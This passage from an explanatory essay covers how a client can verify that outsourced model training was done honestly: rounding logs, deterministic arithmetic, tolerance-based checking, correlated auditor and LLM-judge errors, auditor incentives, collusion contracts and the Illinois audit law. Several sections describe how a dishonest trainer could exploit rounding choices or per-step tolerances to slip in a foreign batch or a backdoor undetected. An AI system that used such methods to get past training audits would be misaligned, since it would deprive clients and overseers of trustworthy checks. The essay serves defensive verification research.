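Srivastava and colleagues doubt that the trainer could gain much this way. All of these models come from the client's own data and settings, so the trainer can't use the log to plant an arbitrary backdoor. The models are also close together, in both weights and outputs, compared with models trained on the same data in a different order. The average distance between outputs was 0.26 between GPU types and 5.3 between data orders. However, these averages come from honest runs, so they don't show what a trainer could achieve by choosing every borderline value with one aim in mind. Srivastava and colleagues leave that question to future research.

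The analysis also assumes that the auditor copies a decision only when its own value is close to the boundary, but its correction rule does not check this. If the auditor computes 2.9 and the log entry is "down", the rule changes the auditor's result from 3 to 2. A dishonest trainer could then shift many millions of values per step, instead of about 25, by one unit in the last place. The auditor can prevent this by checking its own value before applying the rule, and treating the entry as false if that value is too far from the boundary for the two GPUs to have disagreed.

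### RepOps and a fixed order of operations

Arun and colleagues prevent the differences instead of correcting them afterwards. Their library, RepOps, makes every GPU perform the additions in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps adds the terms of each entry one after another. Different threads can still compute different entries at the same time without affecting the outcome, because each entry is a separate sum. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

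The trainer needs no log, and therefore has no rounding choices to exploit. The disadvantage is speed, because a GPU can no longer split one long sum among many threads. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with the standard software on several models:

| Model | GPU | Extra time for use | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
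| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning only) |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama loses less speed on the A100 than the much smaller DistilBERT, partly because large matrices keep a GPU busy even if each sum runs in sequence. Arun and colleagues had also put less effort into optimising some of DistilBERT's operators.

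All parties, including the trainer, have to use RepOps, so the slowdown applies to every run. With five auditors, a 67% overhead raises the total computation from about six times that of an ordinary training run to about ten times.

The version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested supports only 32-bit arithmetic, because fewer GPUs follow a common standard for 16-bit numbers. This weakens one of their arguments for RepOps over rounding logs, that it can work in the lower precisions most modern training uses. They also object to the size of the logs, citing 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. But that figure comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who used the version with 117 million parameters, so the larger model's log would probably be bigger.

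Threads can add numbers in parallel and still follow a fixed order. They can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, as long as every GPU forms the same pairs. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper about its own system for running finished models, describes such a scheme. The system also forbids threads from adding to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes the order of operations depend only on the shape of the matrices. The linear layers of the tested models gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and the models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with the best earlier solution. These results suggest that exact agreement could add much less overhead than the RepOps figures imply, but they come from running trained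 models, which involves no backward pass or optimizer.

### TAO and a tolerance for each operator

*TAO* allows honest results to differ, up to a separate limit for each operator in the network, such as a matrix multiplication. The provider runs the standard GPU software with deterministic settings, which slowed an 8-billion-parameter language model by 0.3%. A challenger reruns the model and starts a dispute if the results differ by more than the limits.

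*TAO* uses two kinds of limit. One follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, under which each operation has a relative error of at most u, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For a sum s of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, the computed result ŝ satisfies

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 numbers whose sizes add up to 100, this limit allows an error of about 0.024. An error that large would occur only if almost every rounding went in the same direction. A probabilistic version of the limit, which assumes that rounding errors partly cancel, grows with the square root of n. For the same numbers, it allows an error of only about 0.0015 at a confidence level of at least 99.93%.

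The other kind of limit comes from measurement. For each model, the researchers ran 50 inputs on four types of GPU and compared every operator's output across every pair of GPUs. They recorded the distribution of differences, including the median and the largest, and took the highest value at each point of the distribution. They multiplied these values by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

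The model's owner commits to the measured limits in advance, so nobody can change them during a dispute. The dispute procedure narrows the disagreement to one operator whose inputs both sides accept. If the provider's output falls outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses by a calculation that anyone can verify. If the output is within that limit, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output also satisfies the measured limits.

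*TAO* therefore offers a different guarantee from *Verde*. In *TAO*, soundness means that the protocol detects deviations beyond the agreed limits, while smaller ones count as correct. One honest challenger is enough to expose an output that exceeds the theoretical limit. For the tighter measured limits, the client also needs an honest majority on the committee. Committee members need little computing power because they rerun only one operator, but a dishonest majority could clear a dishonest provider or convict an honest one.

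To see how much harm a provider could do within the limits, the researchers built attacks that adjust the model's intermediate results until its answer changes. Under the measured limits, none of 1,250 attempts per model succeeded, even with limits three times as loose. The theoretical limits alone would give a careful attacker a real chance. Under the probabilistic version, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B, depending on how unlikely the target answer was. Under the worst-case version, up to 12.6% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on the older model BERT-large.

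### Why tolerances are harder to use in training

These experiments cover single uses of a finished model, where a small error can affect only one answer. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small errors can build up. *TAO* reports that differences do not systematically build up across operators within a single run of a model. But Srivastava and colleagues found that the weights of honest training runs on different GPUs moved further apart over time.

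An auditor could keep the differences small by starting each step from the trainer's last accepted state instead of its own. The foreign batch at step 61,000 would then almost certainly stand out, because a different batch usually changes the weights far more than rounding does. But a dishonest trainer could still alter the weights gradually by keeping each step's change within the tolerance.

Suppose for simplicity that rounding may move a weight by up to some amount *a* at each step. Honest errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so after 100,000 steps they typically add up to no more than about √100,000 × *a*, or 316*a*. A trainer that always pushes in the same direction could move the weight by 100,000*a* without any single step looking suspicious. In real training, later steps might partly cancel this movement or amplify it. A check on each step would therefore need a second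 limit on the total drift, and someone would have to measure how far honest runs drift to set it.

False alarms would also matter more. *TAO* found none in 1,000 honest runs per model, which is good evidence that the per-run rate is below about 0.3%. But a rate of 0.01% could easily go unnoticed in that test, and it would produce about ten false alarms over 100,000 training steps.

### Training on many GPUs

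Identical results are harder to get in large training jobs, where hundreds or thousands of GPUs share each step. Commonly, each GPU calculates weight changes from its part of the batch, and the machines then add up their results in an operation called AllReduce. The order of these additions depends on how many GPUs take part and how they exchange data. To reproduce a 64-GPU run on 8 GPUs, an auditor must therefore compute the same 64 partial results and add them in the same order. The specification has to fix this division of work as well as the data and the seeds.

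Arun and colleagues expect that controlling the order of operations will work here too, but they leave the design to future work, as Srivastava and colleagues do for rounding logs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues achieved exact repeatability on eight processors with modest overhead, but in their design the trainer repeats steps on its own machines, which isn't enough for an auditor with different hardware.

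Some people doubt that exact repetition is practical on a large scale. In 2026 a critic of Cankaya's plan for monitoring data centres argued that every part of the system would have to be deterministic at once, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between machines, any custom code and the data pipeline. A single exception would break the replay, and any software update could too. Owners would have to freeze the whole system or keep retesting it, and this burden would fall on honest and forbidden work alike. They would then have a strong reason to move serious work to unmonitored hardware.

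Cankaya replied that determinism is already normal when companies run finished models, provided the software and settings stay the same. In tests for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, he found only one source of true randomness, which was threads racing to add to a shared total. Otherwise, the software and the shapes of the inputs determine the order of additions, so an auditor who knows both can reproduce it, even on different hardware. He added that AI companies have their own reasons to want determinism, since it makes training more stable.

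The critic accepted this for finished models but not for training, and added that if inspectors learned to dismiss frequent false alarms, they could also dismiss a real one caused by a cheater.

The objection about cost applies mainly to a government that wants to check every job in a data centre for years. A client who wants to audit one job can have all parties use the same software versions until the audit is over. Still, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* listed the best way to validate training as an open research question in August 2026. For a job that needs many GPUs, the safest choice at present is probably to hire auditors who use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer, and who divide the work in the same way. Few organisations besides the trainer's competitors and the large cloud providers are likely to have enough of the right GPUs.

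## How likely it is that one auditor is honest

If five auditors each have a 70% chance of being honest, and their failures are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is honest. But real auditors may share an owner, a data centre, a funder or a software library, so they could fail together. The need for identical reruns makes this worse because it favours auditors who use the same hardware and software.

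### A ceiling that more auditors cannot raise

Suppose that with probability s a common cause makes all the auditors fail at once. It may corrupt them, as a bribe from the trainer would, or blind them, as a fault in shared software would. If no common cause is at work, each auditor is honest with probability h, independently of the others. The client has an honest auditor only if the common cause is absent and at least one of the n auditors is honest, so

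P(at least one is honest) = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)

The second factor can never exceed 1, so the result can never exceed 1 − s. For h = 70%, the formula gives:

| Number of auditors | s = 0 | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 79.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

With s = 5% and five auditors, the client has no honest auditor in about one audit in 19, instead of one in 400. Hiring five more auditors would raise the chance of having at least one honest auditor by only 0.2 percentage points, while halving s would raise it by 2.5 points. A client with five auditors should therefore usually spend its money on making them less alike.

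Several small risks can add up to a large s. If there is a 2% chance that one company secretly controls all the auditors, a 2% chance of a fault in their shared software and a 1% chance that someone has tampered with their shared data centre, then s = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 4.9%.

A cause that affects only some of the auditors does much less harm. Suppose the whole 5% risk comes from the data centre, and the client puts three auditors in one centre and two in another, each with its own independent 5% risk. The chance that nobody is honest is then

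(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3³) × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3²) = 1.0%

The client has reached 99% without hiring anyone new.

### What auditors may have in common

Common ownership is the simplest case, since five companies with one owner are in effect one auditor. A shared data centre is a less obvious link. Arun and colleagues write that a client can expect at least one honest party only if there are many providers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, for example by using the same third-party data centre. Few auditors own enough graphics processors for a large rerun, so many would have to rent them from one of a few cloud companies. If the trainer is one of those companies, the auditors may be checking it on machines it controls.

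Shared software creates a different risk. Honest reruns agree most easily when everyone uses the same library, but a fault in that library then affects the trainer, all the auditors and the referee in the same way. In the running example, suppose all five auditors load their data with a tool that, without their knowledge, fetches each batch from the trainer's server instead of the client's copy. All of them would train on the foreign batch at step 61,000. Their hashes would match the trainer's, and the fifth auditor would report the match in good faith.

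The auditors could reduce this risk if each wrote its own software to the same specification, including the same order of additions. Software engineers have long asked whether programs written separately fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a system compares the outputs. The expected benefit depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

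Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

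Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. The discrepancy was much greater for larger groups. Five or more programs failed together in 119 cases, although under independence the chance of even one such case in the whole experiment would have been below 0.01%.

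Some of the common mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities, so combining programs from different places would not have removed them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

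These results are bad for a majority vote but less so for a 1-of-n scheme, which needs only one correct result and a referee who can recognise it. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same case, so at least 19 were right on each one. A client with all 27 programs and a reliable referee would have received the correct answer in all one million cases, but a client with only five programs might have chosen five that failed together.

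Engineers were already using a similar rule in safety systems. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. In a railway system around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. One correct program is enough to trigger the safe response when the other is wrong, but comparing outputs doesn't reveal a problem when both programs make the same error.

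The experiment covered only one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed their work.

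Proving that failures are independent is even harder than showing that they are not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. A client that wants to measure s has a similar problem, because an audit in which every auditor misses the error looks the same as an audit of an honest trainer. The client would have to plant errors in test runs. To be 95% confident that s is below 5%, it would need 59 such runs in a row in which at least one auditor reported the error, or 299 to be equally confident that s is below 1%. The tests would still show little about bribery, since nobody would bribe the auditors to hide an error that the client had planted.

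### Auditors who rely on language models

Comparing two hashes takes no judgement, but somebody has to turn the contract into a specification, write the code for the rerun and check that the data is what the client ordered. Auditors may increasingly use language models for these tasks. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N-version programming used to be expensive, but that people are experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. The extra programs are of limited use to a client if the models make the same mistakes.

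Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

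Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A client that told five auditors to each use the best available model from a different supplier would therefore get less variety than it might expect.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares a majority vote with the 1-of-n ideal. At least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right for only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

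Reaching 98.4% requires someone who can tell which answer is right, as a referee can in a training dispute. All 15 models failed on the remaining 1.6% of questions, or about one in 60. If they had failed independently, and each had been right only half the time, they would all have been wrong on about one question in 33,000. Because the models tended to fail on the same questions, even a perfect referee could have reached only about 98.4% on this test.

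Other researchers have estimated how many independent models a group is really worth. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between their errors, written ρ, was 0.206, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The standard formula for the effective number of votes gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

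With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/ρ. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so using different models reduced the shared errors but didn't remove them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth only about two independent ones, and that adding judges after the fifth brought almost no benefit.

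These effective numbers measure how much information the combined votes contain. The 1-of-n claim depends instead on the probability that all the judges are wrong at once, which these numbers do not give. They are still a reason not to count ten favourable reports as ten independent pieces of evidence if the same few language models helped to write them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors who make no mistakes may still share a reason to lie, especially if the party they check decides whether to rehire them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

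The rules already contained several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

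- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to the repeated measurements earned more.

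The engineers also repeated measurements at some factories under the old rules. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. In 73% of the audit reports, the figure was just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

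Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones. The factories also reduced their pollution.

We can roughly estimate h from these figures. Under the old rules, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. If auditors wrongly passed 29% of all readings, they concealed about two thirds of the violations, so h was about 35%. Under the new rules, about 38% of readings were over the limit and auditors wrongly passed about 5% of all readings, so h was about 86%. These estimates assume that pollution did not change much between the two measurements and that auditors almost never invented violations.

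With five independent auditors, the chance that at least one is honest would be 88% at h = 35% and over 99.9% at h = 86%. But auditors who all depend on the same factory for their income are not independent. If the factory hires only firms with a reputation for leniency, it may find five that all approve. Random assignment removes this common cause and also makes each auditor more likely to be honest.

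Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Without repeated measurements, for example, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

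A private client that orders a model is in a better position than Gujarat's regulator, because it can choose and pay the auditors itself. It loses this advantage if it lets the trainer recommend the auditors, or if the auditors earn most of their income from other work for the trainer.

### Paying colluders to betray one another

Even auditors the client has chosen can agree to submit the same wrong result. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes two contracts that make such agreements unprofitable when a client gives the same job to two cloud providers and compares the results. The contracts are blockchain programs that hold the parties' money and pay it out automatically.

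The Prisoner's contract requires each provider to pay a deposit before it gets the job. If the results differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. A provider who cheated loses its deposit, and an honest one receives what is left of it after the dispute fee. Suppose the computation costs a provider 80, the client pays each provider 100, a dispute costs 250 and the deposit is 400. The providers' profits are then:

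| What they do | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute the result honestly | 20 | 20 |
| A is honest and B cheats | 170 | −400 |
| Both submit the same wrong result | 100 | 100 |

Collusion pays both providers more than honesty does, because neither has to do the work. But if A expects B to submit the wrong result they agreed on, A earns 170 by betraying B and 100 by going along. B has the same incentive, so neither can trust the other. In general, the deposit has to be larger than the cost of the computation and the dispute fee together, which is 330 here.

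The providers can restore trust in each other with a secret contract, the Colluder's contract, which makes collusion the best choice for both. Suppose A offers B a bribe of 30, and each puts up a further 550, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. If both submit the wrong result, A earns 70 and B earns 130, more than the 20 each would earn honestly. If B betrays A, it earns 170 but loses its 550.

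The client can counter this collusion with the Traitor's contract, which rewards a provider for reporting the collusion while appearing to take part. B secretly reports the agreement before signing it, submits the wrong result as agreed, and gives the client the correct result separately. The third party then finds that both submitted results are wrong. B loses its deposit of 400 and spends 80 on the computation, but it keeps A's bribe of 30 and receives 650 from the client. Its profit is 200, compared with the 130 it would have earned by staying quiet. A loses 430, which is its deposit plus the bribe.

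The client can afford this reward because it has collected both deposits. After the dispute fee and the reward, the client has paid 100 and has the correct result. A provider who makes a false report loses a separate deposit that covers the dispute fee. Dong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two rational providers will not start to collude, since each expects the other to report it. They ran the contracts on Ethereum for less than $1 each in transaction fees. This tested the software, but not how real companies would respond to the incentives.

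### When the contracts fail

The proof assumes two separate companies, each maximising its own profit. If one owner controls both, neither has a reason to betray the other. The contracts therefore reduce the risk of bribery between independent companies, but not the risks of common ownership or common software.

The scheme also requires that no outsider pay the providers to collude. If a trainer or a competitor would gain 10,000 from a hidden backdoor, it could offer the providers far more than the reward for reporting. Dong and colleagues suggest a larger deposit in such cases. But the client seldom knows what a backdoor is worth to someone else, and large deposits exclude small auditors, which leaves fewer to choose from.

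The contracts also treat an innocent mistake as cheating. If reruns on different hardware give different results, an honest provider may lose its deposit because of a rounding difference. Few auditors would accept these terms for a large training job without a reliable way to get identical results.

Finally, the scheme needs a trusted third party that can repeat the whole computation. Rational providers would never give the client a reason to use it, but the threat works only if it exists. A client who could find such a party for a large training run might hire it as the only auditor instead. The dispute procedure could probably replace the third party, because the provider who reports the collusion also supplies a correct result to compare with the wrong one.

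Dong and colleagues analyse only two providers. A reward for reporting might work even better with five, because the client needs only one of them to break the agreement, but someone would have to work out the incentives for the larger group.

### What Illinois requires of auditors

Lawmakers have started to require audits of AI developers, but not in the 1-of-n form. Illinois became the first American state to require them on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Large developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier laws in California and New York impose similar transparency and safety duties, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies the audits as the main difference between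 those laws and the Illinois act.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

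These summaries mention one auditor per developer, so n = 1. The developer retains the auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. A ban on financial interests prevents the auditor from owning shares in the developer, for example, but the auditor can still hope that a favourable report will bring it next year's contract.

The audit also has a different purpose from a rerun, since the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, that framework must cover matters such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor could confirm full compliance without repeating any training steps, and would then have no way to notice a foreign batch.

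Illinois could make its auditors more independent without requiring more auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, each factory still had only one. The Illinois regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have someone else repeat a sample of their checks. Random assignment would require a reasonable number of qualified firms that developers could trust with their secrets.

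## Whether an honest auditor has reason to check

Five auditors with different owners, data centres and software can all skip the rerun, even if none is corrupt. Each may think that the trainer is probably honest, that another auditor will check anyway, and that a rerun costs as much as the training itself. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) calls verifiers lazy if they report a result without checking, and malicious if they check and then misreport the result. Neither kind is honest in the sense used here, but a lazy auditor might become honest if checking were profitable.

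### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer*. They studied blockchains such as Ethereum, where miners at the time earned a reward for adding a block of transactions and were also supposed to check the blocks that others added. Ethereum paid them nothing for checking (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*).

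Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that miners raced to add the next block, so a miner who stopped to check a transaction that required heavy computation fell behind. A miner who skipped the check risked building on an invalid block and losing the reward when others rejected it. When checks took almost no time, miners had little to gain by skipping them. Once checks required more computation, an attacker could either waste the miners' computing power or get them to accept a wrong result. They consider the split of the Bitcoin network on 4 July 2015, which temporarily disrupted the whole system, an example of this dilemma.

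Auditors of training can end up in a similar cycle. If they always check, trainers have no reason to cheat, and the auditors spend money rerunning training without finding any cheating. If the auditors then stop checking, trainers can profit from cheating, which makes it profitable to check again.

### One trainer and one auditor

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse this circle as a game between one party that makes a claim and one that can check it. Applied to training, the game needs four amounts, here with invented figures:

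- K, the cost of a rerun to the auditor: $100,000
- D, the trainer's deposit, which goes to the auditor if it exposes cheating: $400,000
- L, the auditor's loss if it lets cheating through: $100,000
- G, the trainer's gain from undetected cheating: $600,000

The table shows what each side gains or loses, in thousands of dollars, apart from its ordinary fee.

| | Trainer cheats | Trainer is honest |
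|---|---|---|
| Auditor reruns the training | auditor +300, trainer −400 | auditor −100, trainer 0 |
| Auditor skips the rerun | auditor −100, trainer +600 | auditor 0, trainer 0 |

In every cell, one of the two would do better by switching. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its behaviour just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing. Let p be the share of jobs in which the trainer cheats and v the share that the auditor checks. The auditor is indifferent between checking and skipping when

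pD − K = −pL, so p = K / (D + L) = 20%

and the trainer is indifferent between cheating and honesty when

(1 − v)G = vD, so v = G / (D + G) = 60%.

The trainer cheats in 20% of all jobs and the auditor misses 40% of those, so the client accepts a bad model in 8% of all jobs.

Raising the trainer's deposit reduces undetected cheating only modestly, because the auditor checks less often when there is less cheating to find. If D doubles to $800,000, the trainer cheats in 11% of jobs and the auditor checks 43% of jobs, so undetected cheating falls from 8% to 6.3%. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* notes that an infinite penalty would trivially solve the problem but would require the trainer to put down an infinite deposit.

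Raising the auditor's loss works better in the model. With L at $400,000 and D back at $400,000, the trainer cheats in 12.5% of jobs, the auditor still checks 60%, and undetected cheating falls to 5%. But the auditor bears this loss only if someone later discovers that it missed something. Such a discovery is plausible for a rollup, where a successful fraud empties accounts, and much less so for a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

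The cost of a check matters most. For a rollup, Mamageishvili and Felten assume that a check costs $1, the deposits are $1 million and $100,000, and a successful fraud would bring in $1 billion. In equilibrium, fewer than one claim in a million is false, and about one in a billion is both false and unchecked. If a check cost $100,000, the two deposits would have to total about $110 billion to keep cheating equally rare.

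Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than the model predicts, because some people check to protect their reputation or out of public spirit.

### A model that lets the checker guess

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds the option of challenging a result without checking it. The checker loses its deposit if the challenge is wrong and earns half of the other side's deposit if it is correct. If checking is free, the only stable outcome is the intended one, in which nobody cheats, but even a small cost of checking makes that outcome unstable.

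In Landis's example, both deposits are equal, a check costs 1/24 of a deposit, and successful fraud brings in 24 deposits. About 30% of results are false in the published solution, but this is not an equilibrium, because a checker facing so much fraud would do better by always checking. In an equilibrium of the same game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, one result in 12 is false, and the checker skips one check in 25 and never challenges without checking. About one result in 300 is both false and unnoticed. The corrected figures are milder, but they still support Landis's conclusion that the incentives of optimistic rollups do not by themselves produce constant checking and complete honesty.

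Landis also considers compulsory random checks. Cheating becomes unprofitable if the chance of a check is greater than G / (D + G), which is 60% in the training example. The self-interested auditor checks at the same rate in equilibrium, but a compulsory rate stays in force after trainers have become honest, so a rate slightly above 60% would remove the reason to cheat. In Landis's own example, the rate would have to exceed 96%, which saves little compared with checking everything.

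### Why more auditors may check less

With several auditors, each can also hope that another will do the work. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of n auditors gains U if at least one of them checks, perhaps because they all keep the client's business. Whoever checks pays K, which is less than U. Let q be the chance that an auditor skips the check. An auditor that checks ends up with U − K. One that skips gains U only if at least one of the other n − 1 checks, which is worth U(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. The two options are equally good when

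qⁿ⁻¹ = K/U.

All n auditors skip with probability qⁿ, so

P(nobody checks) = (K/U)^(n/(n−1))

| Number of auditors | Each one checks, K/U = 0.1 | Nobody checks, K/U = 0.1 | Nobody checks, K/U = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 46% |

A single auditor always checks, because nobody else will. As the number of auditors grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards K/U. In the earlier estimates, h, the chance that each auditor is honest, was fixed. If honesty depends on incentives, hiring more auditors can lower h enough to make the client less safe.

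The derivation assumes that the auditors have equal costs and benefits, decide without knowing what the others do, and all follow the same strategy. If they could talk, they might agree that one of them checks and the rest share the cost. The check would then happen, but the client would depend on one auditor while paying for several. The formula also treats U as fixed, although the value of a check depends on how often trainers cheat.

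A private reward for whoever finds cheating changes the result. Let w be its expected value, meaning the reward multiplied by the chance that the trainer has cheated, and suppose that every finder receives it in full. The condition becomes

qⁿ⁻¹ = (K − w)/U.

If K/U = 0.1 and w is half of K, the chance that nobody checks falls to 2.4% with five auditors and 3.6% with ten. If w is at least K, everyone checks, but trainers who expect this will cheat less, which lowers w again.

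Mamageishvili and Felten calculate the equilibrium when auditors who catch cheating share the reward. The chance that at least one auditor checks is G / (D + G), where G is what the trainer gains from undetected cheating and D is what it loses if caught. At that rate the trainer does equally well by cheating or being honest, however many auditors there are. Cheating still becomes more frequent as auditors join, because each expects a smaller share of the reward and so finds checking worthwhile only if cheating is more likely. In their rollup example, going from one checker to ten raises the rate of false claims from 0.9 to 5 per million.

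In the training example, the same formulas give a worse result for five auditors than for one. Each auditor checks only 17% of jobs, the trainer cheats in 30% of them instead of 20%, and undetected cheating rises from 8% to 12%. This assumes that auditors who skip a check lose nothing if another auditor exposes the trainer. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend using as few checkers as possible, and having more than one only in case some go offline. Their advice applies when auditors earn money only by finding cheating, so a client who wants several auditors has to pay them in some other way.

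### Fees and bounties

Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to assume that a large public system will contain even one participant who will check honestly and diligently without pay. They examine two obvious ways to pay for checking. A fee for each check attracts people, but they can collect it without looking at the result, and a higher fee does not change this. A bounty for each error found rewards real work, but it motivates people to check only if they believe there are errors to find.

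Tas, Adler and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Accountable Safety for Rollups* that the incentive to check must not depend on whether fraud occurs. A system has to reward checking, or punish failure to check, even when every result is correct. It could plant errors of its own, require proof that checkers did the work, or test checkers at random.

### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit plants errors so that checkers always have something to find. On average, the party that does the computation must submit a wrong answer in one task out of 1,000:

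1. It commits to two answers by publishing their hashes, one correct and one deliberately wrong.
2. A secret random number it chose earlier, combined with the hash of the next block on the blockchain, determines which answer it must submit.
3. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer before they learn the secret number.
4. If the error was planted, those who challenged it share a jackpot, and the client receives the correct answer.

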